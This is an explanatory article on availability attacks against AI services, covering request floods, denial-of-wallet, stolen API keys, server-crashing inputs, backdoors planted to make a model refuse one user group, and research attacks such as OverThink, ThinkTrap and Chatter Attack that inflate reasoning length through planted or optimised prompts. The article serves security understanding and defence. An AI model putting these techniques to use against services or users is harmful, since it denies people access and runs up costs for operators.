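# Availability attacks on AI services: denial of service and the deliberate exclusion of user groups

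## What availability means for an AI service

An availability attack stops the people entitled to use an AI service from using it. An AI service is any system that runs an AI model for users over a network, such as a public chatbot, a coding assistant, a translation site, or a programming interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. The familiar kind of attack floods the machines that run the model until nobody gets an answer in reasonable time, or runs up a bill the operator cannot pay. A less familiar kind leaves the machines running well but makes the service turn away one group, such as users over sixty or speakers of one language, while working normally for everyone else.

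Information security treats availability as one of three basic properties, alongside confidentiality and integrity. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), a reporting scheme for AI security incidents, takes its definitions of all three from the international standard ISO/IEC 27000. Confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people or processes, integrity means accuracy and completeness, and availability means being "accessible and usable on demand by an authorized entity". An outsider who extracts private records from a chatbot's training data breaches confidentiality, and one who plants a web page that makes the chatbot recommend a fraudulent product breaches integrity. If a user asks a question and gets no usable answer, the chatbot is unavailable to that user.

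The words "on demand" mean that the service must respond in time. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose models must keep making decisions in real time to hold the car on the road. A correct decision that arrives late is useless. The words "an authorized entity" mean that availability applies to each person entitled to the service, so a chatbot that answers 99 of every 100 users is still unavailable to the other one.

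A denial-of-service attack makes a service unusable or unacceptably slow for legitimate users. A denial-of-wallet attack leaves the service running but raises its operator's computing costs. A group-targeted denial-of-service attack makes a service refuse or fail one group of users while it serves the others normally.

### Training and inference

Qi and colleagues divide availability into two kinds. Training-stage availability means that training produces a valid and usable model. Inference-stage availability means that the trained model answers on demand and in time (inference is running a trained model on new input). A web server has no close counterpart to the training stage, because its developers write the code that determines its behaviour. A model learns its behaviour from data, much of which may come from strangers.

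Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. It threatens training-stage availability when it damages the whole model indiscriminately. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an early case from 2008. Nelson and colleagues wrote training examples of spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate email. Spam filters trained on these examples flagged more legitimate email as spam. The filters still ran at full speed, but these errors gave their owners good reason to switch them off.

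Qi and colleagues describe three attacks on availability at the inference stage. In resource depletion, an attacker sends so many dummy requests that the system cannot serve normal users. "Sponge examples" are inputs that maximise the energy and time a model spends on them. In prompt injection, an attacker slips text into the model's input and the model treats it as an instruction, so it works on a pointless task or ignores the real one.

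### Where NIST draws the lines

NIST defines an availability breakdown as interference that keeps other people or programs from getting "timely and reliable access" to an AI system's outputs or functions (Vassilev et al.). An attacker may begin the interference during training or after deployment, but users typically feel the effects only after deployment.

For predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast, Vassilev and colleagues give three routes to a breakdown:

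- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model's parameters directly. It is a particular worry in federated learning, a form of training in which many participants send model updates, not data, to a central server;
- energy-latency attacks, which drive up the computation each query needs and which require nothing more than the ability to send queries.

For generative AI they add hostile prompts, whether the attacker types them or hides them in a document that the model will read.

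The taxonomy treats attacks on the platform beneath the model as a matter for traditional cybersecurity, so it does not cover a flood of junk traffic against a chatbot's login page. A user who cannot log in because of the flood has still lost availability as NIST defines it.

Poisoning is awkward to classify. For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues count poisoning as an availability attack when it degrades the model on all inputs. They count targeted poisoning as an integrity attack, along with backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and that appear only when a particular trigger is present. They include attacks on a subpopulation, a subset of the data or users that shares features such as age band and occupation, under targeted poisoning. Under this scheme, poisoning a model to refuse every question from elderly nurses is an integrity violation, even though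 the nurses cannot obtain the system's outputs, which is the definition of an availability breakdown. For planted prompts in generative AI, however, Vassilev and colleagues do count selective damage, such as blocking a chatbot's search function, as an availability attack.

*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) called attacks on integrity and availability closely related in goal and method, and counted loss of quality, speed and access as harms to availability. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) explains common availability attacks as the result of large-scale violations of the integrity of a system's output. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats both as one risk area. The labels conflict mostly because some describe the attacker's method and others describe what the user loses. The user's loss is the better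 guide to who can use a service, so a planted refusal belongs under availability however the attacker planted it.

### The path of one request

When a user types a question into a chatbot, the request first reaches a gateway, which checks the user's login and then a rate limit. The rate limit caps how many requests or tokens one account may send in a given time. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and providers usually bill by the token. An attacker with thousands of machines can overwhelm the gateway. An attacker who wants only one victim offline needs fewer resources. He can use up the victim's allowance with a stolen access key or, if the service locks accounts after several wrong passwords, lock the victim out by entering wrong passwords.

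The next component is the safety filter, a separate model or rule that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. It needs its own computing capacity, which an attacker can exhaust. An attacker can also make the filter block another user's request by getting suspicious-looking text into it, for instance through a document that the user asks the chatbot to summarise.

A request that passes the filter waits in a queue for a processor. In the simplest textbook queue, with random arrivals and a single server, the average time from joining the queue to finishing is

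1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of requests the server can finish per second and λ is the number that arrive. With μ = 100 and λ = 80, that comes to 0.05 seconds. If an attacker adds 19 requests per second, it comes to a full second, twenty times as long, for a rise in traffic of less than a quarter. Real chat services have many processors and more complicated schedules, so the figures do not carry over, but the shape of the curve does: close to capacity, a little extra load costs everyone a great deal of waiting. Users see it as a longer time to first token, the wait between sending a request and seeing the first piece of the answer. AI services are exposed here for a plain reason that the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* mentions. Their computation is heavy, and the number of requests to a public service, such as an online translator, swings widely even without an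 attacker.

Under continuous batching, one processor serves many requests at once, typically producing one more token for each of them at every step. New requests join the batch as others finish. The batch has a limited number of places, so requests that run for minutes keep out requests that need only seconds.

Each request in the batch also takes up memory. To avoid rereading the whole conversation for every new token, the model holds a KV cache, a store of intermediate results (the "keys" and "values" of its attention layers) for every token so far. In a common design the size per token is

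2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number needs about 328 kilobytes of cache for each token. A conversation of 2,000 tokens takes roughly two-thirds of a gigabyte, and one of 100,000 tokens takes about 33 gigabytes, a large part of the memory on a high-end processor. Operators can shrink the cache, but it still grows with length, so a few very long requests can crowd out dozens of ordinary ones. Once memory is full, the scheduler must delay new requests, or evict running ones and redo their work later.

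The model then generates the answer token by token until it produces an end-of-text marker or reaches a length limit. The amplification ratio is the number of output tokens divided by the number of input tokens, so a 20-token question that draws a 4,000-token answer has a ratio of 200. Reasoning models can reach high ratios on short questions because they write out long reasoning before the answer. An attacker may also want to cut the answer short. Vassilev and colleagues describe a planted instruction that makes the model emit its end-of-text marker, so that the user receives an empty reply. Some services then run the safety filter again on the answer, which gives an attacker another chance to trigger it.

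Finally, availability depends on someone paying for the service. A company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model usually pays per token. At an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens, a 10,000-token answer costs ten cents, and a million such answers cost $100,000. Many operators set a spending cap for this reason. With a cap, an attack that would have run up the bill instead stops the service for everyone once the attacker's requests have used up the budget.

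### Three ways to deny service

An attacker can exhaust the network connections, batch slots, memory or money that the service depends on, so other users' requests have to compete with the attacker's.

An attacker can also make the system refuse or fail without exhausting its resources, by tripping the safety filter, planting an instruction that forbids the use of a tool, or corrupting the model before anyone deploys it. The corruption can happen outside the company that first trained the model. Vassilev and colleagues point out that applications often rely on models that third parties have trained or fine-tuned, and many developers customise a model with an adapter, a small set of added weights (often a LoRA) that people share and download. A malicious adapter introduces its behaviour into every service that installs it.

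The remaining way is to make the system refuse or fail only one group, and a backdoor suits this well. In BadNets, the 2017 work that introduced backdoor poisoning, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then gave the attacker's label to any image with the patch. For a chatbot, the trigger could be something that members of a group commonly reveal about themselves, such as an age or a job, and the attacker's chosen output could be a refusal. The attacker may not need a backdoor if the model already treats the group worse and there is a way to bring that out.

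### Why the uptime figure stays normal

Operators commonly report uptime, the share of time or requests for which the service responded. The server records a refusal as a successful response, so refusing to answer a group of users does not lower uptime. Refusals arrive promptly and are usually shorter than real answers, so many of them can even improve the average speed. Monitoring that sends a test question every minute will also miss the problem unless the question appears to come from the excluded group.

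Algorithmic discrimination is the name for unjustified worse treatment of a group by an automated system. One simple measure of unequal treatment is the demographic parity difference, the gap between two groups in the share of favourable outcomes. For a chatbot the favourable outcome might be an answered question:

| | Questions asked | Questions answered | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 98 | 98% |
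| Group B | 100 | 75 | 75% |

The demographic parity difference is 98 − 75 = 23 percentage points. With samples of this size, the margin of error is roughly nine points either way, so a gap of 23 is very unlikely to be due to chance, though a gap of five could easily be.

The gap barely affects the total when group B is small. If B sends 2% of the traffic, the overall share of answered questions is 0.98 × 98% + 0.02 × 75%, or about 97.5%, half a point below what it would be without the gap. Shutting B out completely would lower the total to about 96%. Vassilev and colleagues observe that operators can usually detect indiscriminate poisoning from standard performance metrics because it degrades them so much. Excluding a small group changes those metrics very little.

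The measure doesn't detect a service that fails both groups equally, because the gap is then zero. The gap can also be large simply because people in group B asked more questions that the service ought to refuse. Testers avoid this second problem by using the same questions for both groups and changing only what the user reveals about themselves.

### Accident, policy and attack

A gap that remains after this test does not show that anyone attacked the service. The model may have accidentally learned from unbalanced training data to misread one dialect as abusive. The operator may have decided to exclude people, for example by barring children or withdrawing from a country whose laws it cannot comply with. Or an attacker may have caused the exclusion on purpose, against the operator's wishes. Only the last of these is an availability attack, though the other two can do as much harm.

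Bieringer and colleagues make a similar distinction for incident reports. They argue that an unethical use of AI is fundamentally different from a security incident because it has no attacker, and they want reports to record the attacker's malicious intent. Their definition of an incident also requires actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or violations of human rights. A flood of requests that slows a chatbot for an afternoon might not qualify, but excluding people from a service because of their age or origin might well qualify as an incident because it violates their rights.

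Policy raises a different difficulty, since the operator decides who is authorised. Someone the operator openly excludes is no longer an authorised user, so strictly he has lost no availability, and any complaint he has is about discrimination. An operator that sells a service to everybody but secretly degrades it for some customers is harder to classify. Those customers do not get the service they are entitled to, but the system is working as its owner intends, and any remedy lies in discrimination or consumer law. An employee who introduces the same behaviour without the operator's knowledge is an attacker.

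The same flaw can also cause an accident or enable an attack. Qi and colleagues remark that a failure that would happen by chance once in a million times may happen every time if an attacker controls the conditions that cause it. If a model accidentally learns to refuse one group, somebody can attack that group by triggering the refusals deliberately. The refusals may look identical in the logs, so an investigator needs other evidence to tell an accident from an attack, such as who supplied the training data or the adapter, or who wrote the text that triggered the refusals.

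## Floods, overload and run-up bills

The simplest way to deny people an AI service is to send it more requests than it can handle. Attackers usually send them from many computers at once, because the operator could block the address of a single one. They do this with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines such as home routers and cameras. This is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack.

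A network-layer flood fills the victim's connection with junk packets so that genuine requests cannot get through. Attackers often enlarge it by reflection, sending small queries to public servers with the victim's address forged as the sender, so that the servers send much larger replies to the victim. An application-layer flood consists of properly formed web requests, which the service has to process one by one. Cloudflare (2026), which carries and filters traffic for much of the web, estimated in its report on the first half of the year that 100 megabits per second is enough to overwhelm a server or website. At 100 gigabits per second, a flood can knock most unprotected data centres offline.

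Overloading a language model takes much less traffic. Suppose a chatbot can answer 100 questions per second and each question is about 2 kilobytes. An attacker could overload it with 120 questions per second, or about 2 megabits per second, which an ordinary home connection can carry. To get that many requests past the login and the rate limit, though, the attacker usually needs many accounts or stolen keys.

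### Why the wait grows so fast

The formula for the average time in the simple queue described earlier, 1 / (μ − λ) for capacity μ and load λ, comes from two facts. With random arrivals and one server, the average number of requests in the system is λ / (μ − λ). That number also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each request stays, so dividing it by λ gives the time. For a server that can finish 100 requests per second:

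| Requests arriving per second | Average number in the system | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.02 seconds |
| 80 | 4 | 0.05 seconds |
| 90 | 9 | 0.1 seconds |
| 95 | 19 | 0.2 seconds |
| 99 | 99 | 1 second |

Requests arrive in bursts, and a server uses its spare capacity to clear the backlog each burst leaves. At 80 percent load a fifth of its capacity is spare, but at 99 percent only a hundredth is, so requests from one burst are still waiting when the next arrives.

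The formula no longer applies above capacity, because the queue keeps growing. Suppose ordinary users send 80 requests per second and an attacker adds 40. The server finishes 100 of the 120, and the backlog grows by 20 every second. After ten minutes, 12,000 requests are waiting, and a new one waits two minutes. If the attacker then stops, the server has spare capacity for only 20 requests per second, so clearing the backlog takes another ten minutes. Real services limit the length of the queue and reject the excess, but users who get an error tend to retry, which adds to the load.

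Cloudflare found that more than 90% of the network-layer attacks it blocked in the first half of 2026 ended within ten minutes, but warned that the after-effects of a short burst can take hours or days to clear.

### Attacks on AI services

The best-known flood against an AI company hit OpenAI in November 2023. OpenAI first reported problems on 7 November and a major outage on 8 November. ChatGPT was down for about 90 minutes that day, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at first blamed demand for newly launched features. OpenAI then attributed the outages to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack", as SecurityWeek reported, and a group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility on Telegram.

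OpenAI could inspect its own traffic, so its judgement that this was a flood is fairly strong evidence, even though it used the cautious word "reflective". The group's claim is weaker evidence, because anyone can claim responsibility for an outage that is already in the news. *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI* also described an apparent link between the group and the Kremlin, but in October 2024 US prosecutors charged two Sudanese nationals with running the group, which makes that link look doubtful.

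On 27 January 2025, a week after its R1 reasoning model made it famous, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek temporarily restricted new registrations, blaming large-scale malicious attacks. Existing users could still log in. The Chinese security company QiAnXin reported seeing botnets join the attack at the end of that month. DeepSeek was also receiving a huge number of genuine new users at the time, so it's hard to say how much of the trouble the attackers caused.

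Network operators see attacks across many services, though in less detail for any one victim. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) describes month-on-month increases of as much as 347% in application-layer flood traffic against generative AI companies in September 2025, or about four and a half times the previous month's level. That figure is the highest spike in a sample of leading services, and the report gives no starting volume. It presents the rise alongside news coverage of public unease about AI, which is a guess at motive.

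Cloudflare's 2026 reports give no separate figure for AI companies, so they show only the general level of attacks. Cloudflare (2026) counted 18.2 million network-layer attacks between July and September, about three times as many as in the same months of 2025. Of these, 98% stayed under 1 gigabit per second. Attacks above 1 terabit per second fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251, after police action against four large botnets. The American network company Akamai reported a 104% rise in application-layer attacks in 2026 and attributed it to botnets for hire and attack scripts written with the help of AI. Hiring part of a large botnet cost a few hundred to a few thousand dollars in 2025, according to Yoachimik and Pacheco. Cloudflare and Akamai sell protection against floods, and they count the attacks they blocked, most of which presumably caused no outage.

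### Outages without an attacker

The major outages of 2026 for which AI companies have published causes look quite different from deliberate floods. OpenAI (2026) reported that on 2 June a faulty configuration made one of its internal services repeatedly open connections to a shared system, using up capacity that other services needed. To users, the effects would have looked much like those of a flood: responses slowed, ChatGPT users could not log in, and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, rejected legitimate requests with the error code for sending too many.

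DDoS protection caused part of the next outage. According to OpenAI (2026), routine maintenance at an infrastructure provider went wrong on 23 July and cut off traffic to one region. After service began to recover, the provider's automatic DDoS protection switched on in more regions and dropped traffic that OpenAI needed, which set off a second wave of failures. The incident lasted almost seven hours. Two days later, an incompatible configuration update broke logins. Engineers removed the update, but an automated system put it back (OpenAI, 2026).

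Then, on 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed within hours of one another. Claude is the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, and Grok that of SpaceXAI, which some reports still call xAI. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* give most of the times and causes below, and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* the length of Grok's outage:

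| Service | Trouble began (UTC) | Main trouble ended (UTC) | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 13:23 | 16:16 | an infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | about 17:07 | an outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | about 14:43 | about 15:17 | a routing error |

Nobody has produced evidence of a coordinated attack, though it was an obvious guess. No company named a common cause, and International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* noted that nobody had publicly identified a DDoS attack behind the failures.

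The failures could be connected in ordinary ways. According to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*, Anthropic agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. Colossus 1 is in Memphis, and after the outage there SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" without naming them. One fault may therefore have taken down both Grok and Claude, though neither company has confirmed it. Anthropic's recorded start time is seven minutes earlier than Grok's, which seems to count against this explanation, but companies often log start times only roughly.

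ITPro reported that users on X suggested people locked out of Grok and Claude had moved to ChatGPT. The extra traffic could in principle have overloaded it, since a service running at 80% of capacity needs only a quarter more traffic to reach its limit. But OpenAI's routing error is enough to explain ChatGPT's first failure. ChatGPT and Codex later had a second spell of errors, and Xinhua reported only that mitigation measures had resolved it.

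The evidence is even weaker for Google's Gemini, which some reports counted as a fourth affected service. Users complained, but CircleID found that Google had acknowledged no Gemini incident and that its record of service problems showed none for that day.

### Why an outage is weak evidence of an attack

AI services often fail without being attacked. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026) summarised an analysis by Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector. Ookla counted the days on which a service drew more than ten times its usual number of complaints. Across four large AI apps, there were six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them Claude's. The count probably overstates how much reliability fell, because a fast-growing service gets more complaints simply by having more users. Ookla attributed the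 increase to rapid growth, failures at cloud providers and more complex workloads, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* (2026).

Suppose, for illustration, that a service has fifty bad days from its own faults for every two that attackers cause. Someone who knows only that today is a bad day should then put the chance of an attack at 2 in 52, or about 4%. Several services failing together raises that estimate, but by less than it seems to, because accidents can also hit several services at once. Rival services may rent the same data centres, and users who leave a failing service can overload the ones they switch to.

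Claims of responsibility are weak evidence of an attack because they are easy to make. Cloudflare noted that within 72 hours of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026, researchers recorded 149 claims by politically motivated hackers to have flooded 110 organisations. Operators also have reasons to prefer one explanation to another, since an attack may be less embarrassing than a botched update, or more embarrassing if customers expected better protection. Traffic records are more useful because they can show where the requests came from and whether they had a pattern that real users would not produce. They are stronger evidence if an independent network operator saw the same thing.

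When an AI service fails, there may be little evidence at first about whether it was attacked. In mid-October 2026, DeepSeek acknowledged a partial outage affecting its chat service and API, and it was still looking for the cause when International Business Times published *DeepSeek Down?*. The January 2025 attack on DeepSeek is a poor reason to assume that this outage was also an attack, particularly as the company had recorded twelve incidents in the previous 30 days, most of them short.

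### Bills instead of outages

A denial-of-wallet attack runs up the bill of a customer who pays for a model by the token, such as a shop with a chatbot on its website. The attacker sends the chatbot many questions, or fewer questions written to be expensive. The service may stay fast throughout, because the company that hosts the model has plenty of machines and charges for their use. The shop then has to pay the bill or switch the chatbot off.

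The bill grows in proportion to the number of requests running at once:

cost per hour = simultaneous requests × tokens per second for each × 3,600 × price per token

If output tokens cost $10 per million, 100 simultaneous requests producing 50 tokens per second each cost $180 an hour, or $4,320 a day. A thousand such requests cost $43,200 a day. An owner who checks the account once a month could lose a very large sum before discovering the attack.

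Stealing an API key is often easier than going through a victim's chatbot. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request so that the provider knows whom to charge. Developers sometimes leave keys in public code, and intruders collect them from poorly protected servers. A thief with a working key can send requests straight to the provider, which charges the key's owner. He usually wants free use of the model, or something to sell, and any loss of availability is a side effect. The owner loses service when the thief uses up the allowance or the provider cancels the key.

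In May 2024, the security company Sysdig described one such theft and named the practice "LLMjacking". Intruders broke into a server through an old flaw in a web framework, took the owner's cloud credentials and tested which hosted language models they could reach with them. Sysdig found signs that the intruders meant to sell access to others. It estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day, though no one is known to have paid such a bill. The estimate is a worst case that assumes the thief uses an expensive model up to its limit in several regions at once.

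### OWASP's "Unbounded Consumption"

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community, groups these attacks under one heading in its list of the ten most serious risks in applications built on language models. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines the risk as an application that lets users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences". The category covers floods of requests, oversized inputs, unusually demanding questions and denial of wallet. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* explains that OWASP widened an earlier entry that covered only denial of service.

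Unbounded Consumption was tenth in the 2025 OWASP list. Real Python's reference page *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists it sixth in the 2026 revision. The higher rank reflects how seriously the list's compilers take the risk, but it doesn't measure how often attacks happen.

The category is also wider than availability, because OWASP includes attempts to copy a model by collecting its answers. *ChatGPT under attack?* (The News International, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed such a campaign in the autumn of 2026. More than 15,000 accounts had tried to "distil" the model behind ChatGPT, which means using its answers to train another model. The copiers needed ChatGPT to keep working, so this was not an attack on availability, although headlines called it an attack on ChatGPT.

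The number of accounts still matters for availability. If 15,000 accounts each send one request every two minutes, 125 requests arrive every second. No single account looks busy, but together they would overload the server in the queue example. That load would barely affect a service as large as ChatGPT, but a small one could fail under it.

### One request that stops a server

OWASP's examples also include a single very large input that uses up a server's memory and may crash it. This attack requires only a flaw in the program that runs the model, not a botnet or a stolen key. The program should answer a malformed request with an error message and keep running, but if its programmers did not foresee that kind of malformed request, the error can stop the whole process.

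vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, had two such flaws in 2025. In the flaw numbered CVE-2025-48942 (CVE numbers are public identifiers for security flaws), the trouble lay in a feature that lets developers prescribe the format of an answer. If the prescribed format was itself invalid, the request shut down the server. In CVE-2025-48956, one web request with an enormous header could exhaust the server's memory, and the sender did not even need to log in. vLLM's developers released corrected versions for both, but an operator who has not installed them remains exposed.

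When a request crashes a server, the server loses every answer in progress along with its KV cache, and under continuous batching there may be dozens. It then has to load the model into memory again, which can take minutes for a large one. If the system that distributes requests among the servers automatically resends failed ones, it may pass the harmful request to the next server and crash that too. A rate limit doesn't prevent this, since the attacker can stay far below it. The cause is easier to establish than after a flood, because an engineer who finds the last request in the logs can send it to a test server and see whether that crashes as well.

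## Requests built to be expensive

One valid request can take eighty times as much computation as another that looks much like it, because the model writes a very long answer and the servers have to generate every token. Attackers cause this without flooding or crashing the server, by wording a question in a certain way or planting text where a model will read it.

### What one request costs

For a customer who pays by the token, the cost of a request is

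cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Suppose a provider charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. An exchange with 500 tokens in and 500 out costs $0.002 + $0.010 = $0.012. A 100-token question that draws a 50,000-token answer costs $0.0004 + $1.00, or about a dollar, which is 83 times as much for a question a fifth as long. Some current services allow answers of that length, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which can write about 65,000 tokens according to Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*.

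Output costs more than input because it takes more work. The model reads the whole question in one pass, but runs another full pass for every token it writes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the provider's own cost as

C ≈ κ × (L_in + L_rp + L_out)

where κ is the cost of processing one token and the three lengths count the tokens in the question, the reasoning and the final answer. The true cost grows faster than this, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so part of the work grows with the square of the length.

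For a reasoning model, L_rp is often by far the largest term. It is also the easiest to inflate, because it isn't fixed in advance and depends on how the model interprets the question. Providers normally bill reasoning as output even when the user never sees it, so a two-line answer can cost a dollar.

### Who pays for the long answer

Under metered access the sender pays for every token, so the provider profits from an attacker who uses his own account if its list price is above its cost. A thousand of the 50,000-token answers would cost him about $1,000. The attack makes sense only if it harms other users by more than he spends, or if somebody else pays, as in the key thefts and denial-of-wallet attacks described earlier. Somebody else also pays when the attacker plants text in a document that the victim's software fetches.

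Under flat-rate access, the provider pays for the extra computation. At list prices, twenty of the 50,000-token answers would use up a $20 monthly subscription, though the provider's real cost is presumably lower. Liu and colleagues point out that subscriptions tend to limit messages more than tokens. An attacker therefore does the most damage by making each message as long as possible.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) noted in *ThinkTrap* that several hosting companies offered open models for free to attract users, so an attacker could have used them entirely at the provider's expense. Only the rate limit restricts such an attacker, and he can get around it by opening more accounts.

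### Sponge examples and answers that do not end

*Sponge Examples*, published by Shumailov and colleagues in 2021, gave these inputs their name. Some processors save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and a neural network normally produces many zeros. An input that leaves fewer zeros therefore uses more energy. The effect was larger in language systems, because a strange string may break into many tokens or make a translator write a much longer output. The researchers found such inputs with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters its best candidates and keeps those that use the most time or energy. One version of the attack used the model's internals, and another needed only measurements of time or energy.

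They reported energy use 10 to 200 times higher on the models they attacked. They also raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator, a commercial service, from about a millisecond to about six seconds. That is still one of the clearest results against a live product, though a translator of that period is very different from a modern chatbot. When Li and colleagues ran a sponge-style search against eight recent language models, it generally needed a larger budget than their own method to produce long answers, but it did better on Llama 3.2 when the budget was very small.

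Later attacks on chatbots targeted the end-of-text marker, which has some probability of coming next at every step of the answer. Dong and colleagues (2025), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble On*, searched for prompts that keep this probability low. The search uses the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output, so the attacker needs a copy of the model's weights. On 13 open models, these prompts produced answers roughly 2 to 13 times as long as normal.

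This approach has proved fragile. A model usually picks each token partly at random, and one unexpected choice can lead it to finish normally. The prompts also tend to look like gibberish, so a filter for improbable text can catch them. Miao, Cao and colleagues (*Chatter Attack*, 2026) tried the Engorgio method on a small DeepSeek reasoning model with school mathematics problems, and the average answer grew only from 424 tokens to 569. They were promoting a rival attack, so they had little reason to make Engorgio perform well.

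An attacker may not need a search. Wang and colleagues wrote ordinary instructions that ask for very long, heavily structured answers. Across 1,000 variations on one open model, the output was on average 11.8 times as long as the input. Preparing these prompts cost 100 to 500 times less than using the search methods, and filters for strange text don't catch them. Because the prompts are ordinary and some users do want very long answers, it is hard to call any single one an attack.

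### Drawing out a model's reasoning

Attackers can raise the cost of running a reasoning model by making it reason for longer. In *OverThink* (2025), Kumar, Roh and colleagues hid decoy problems in public text of the kind that an application retrieves to answer a question. When a user asks an innocent question, the application fetches the page, and the model works through the decoy before giving the correct answer. The attacker only needs to be able to edit a page that the application reads, without ever contacting the model, and the application's owner pays for the extra reasoning. The researchers tested the attack on OpenAI's commercial models o1, o1-mini and o3-mini and on the open DeepSeek-R1, and the largest increase in reasoning was 46-fold.

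The 46-fold figure is a maximum. Miao and colleagues ran four versions of OverThink on three open models, and the answers ranged from about half the normal length to about seven times it. They used mathematics problems where the original work used questions about retrieved text, so their results don't contradict the original ones, but they do suggest that an attacker can't count on an increase close to 46-fold.

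ThinkTrap, an attack built by Li and colleagues, works on services whose internals the attacker cannot see, using only the length of each answer to guide its search. The program starts with a list of 20 numbers, expands it with a fixed random matrix and matches the result to the nearest tokens in an open model's vocabulary, which gives a 20-token prompt. It sends the prompt, counts the tokens in the answer, and then tries new lists close to the ones that drew the longest answers. Searching over 20 numbers is practical, whereas a full numerical description of a 100-token prompt can contain more than 400,000 numbers.

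The researchers tested eight models through a public routing service, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, an OpenAI reasoning model and DeepSeek-R1, and cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens. For four of the eight, a search using 10,000 tokens was enough to find a prompt whose answer reached the cut-off. The search cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek-R1 and 10 cents for Gemini. The OpenAI model needed 100,000 tokens, which cost 44 cents. Only two full-length answers and some shorter ones fit within 10,000 tokens, so those four models probably gave long answers to odd prompts quite often even before any optimisation.

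The prompts that worked on a small DeepSeek model built on Llama drew fewer than 800 tokens from other Llama models and mostly failed on newer models from other companies. They did work on models trained on the same DeepSeek reasoning examples. The weakness therefore seems to come from the later training data, and an attacker would have to search for new prompts for each family of models.

Searching for prompts that produce long answers gets slower as it succeeds, because better prompts take longer to test. Liu and colleagues avoided this by training a small predictor. It uses the internal activity of an open model that has just processed a prompt to estimate, in about 0.2 milliseconds, how long the reasoning would run. They then used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach another language model to write short prompts with long predicted reasoning. The estimates are rough, with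 a correlation with the real length of 0.75 on the model used to train the predictor and 0.56 on others. But the prompts read like normal hard questions, and a detector that checked both prompts and answers caught 1.6% of them.

Across seven open models and three commercial ones (Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3), the answers averaged 18,759 tokens. The amplification ratio averaged 287, but the answers were only six to seven times as long as answers to ordinary questions. At $20 per million output tokens, such an answer costs about 38 cents, compared with about 6 cents for a normal one.

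Reasoning models often stop to question a step and start again, and Miao and colleagues exploit this behavior. Their Chatter Attack puts 20 extra tokens before the user's question. A search chooses these tokens to make the model open with a short expression of doubt, give that phrase weight when it later reconsiders a step, and stay uncertain about its next word. A short opening phrase is easier to target than a long output, because random word choices soon make a long output diverge from the target.

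With full access to the weights, the attack raised the small DeepSeek model's average answer on school mathematics from 424 tokens to 13,346, making it 31.5 times as long. The time per answer rose from 4.7 seconds to 105. On the same problems, answers became 7.8 times as long for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and 3.3 times as long for QwQ-32B, which already reasons at length. A version that does not need the weights made the DeepSeek model's answers 18.5 times as long. Its search still relies on the model's token probabilities, which popular services typically withhold, according to Li and colleagues.

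The Chatter results also show a direct loss of availability. The DeepSeek model's accuracy on the school problems fell from 99% to 70%, mainly because many answers hit the length limit before they reached a conclusion. If an attacker plants such text in a document, someone who asks about it may wait a minute or two, pay for thousands of tokens and get no answer.

### Agents and long chains of tool calls

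An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and reading what they return. Normally the model receives the whole history again at each step, so the cost of a task grows faster than the number of steps. Suppose an agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions, and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, 200 of which the model writes itself. At the prices above:

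| Steps | Total input tokens | Total output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20,000 | 1,000 | $0.10 |
| 50 | 1,325,000 | 10,000 | $5.50 |

Ten times as many steps cost 55 times as much. Many providers discount input they have recently processed, which makes the cost rise less steeply, but it still rises faster than the number of steps.

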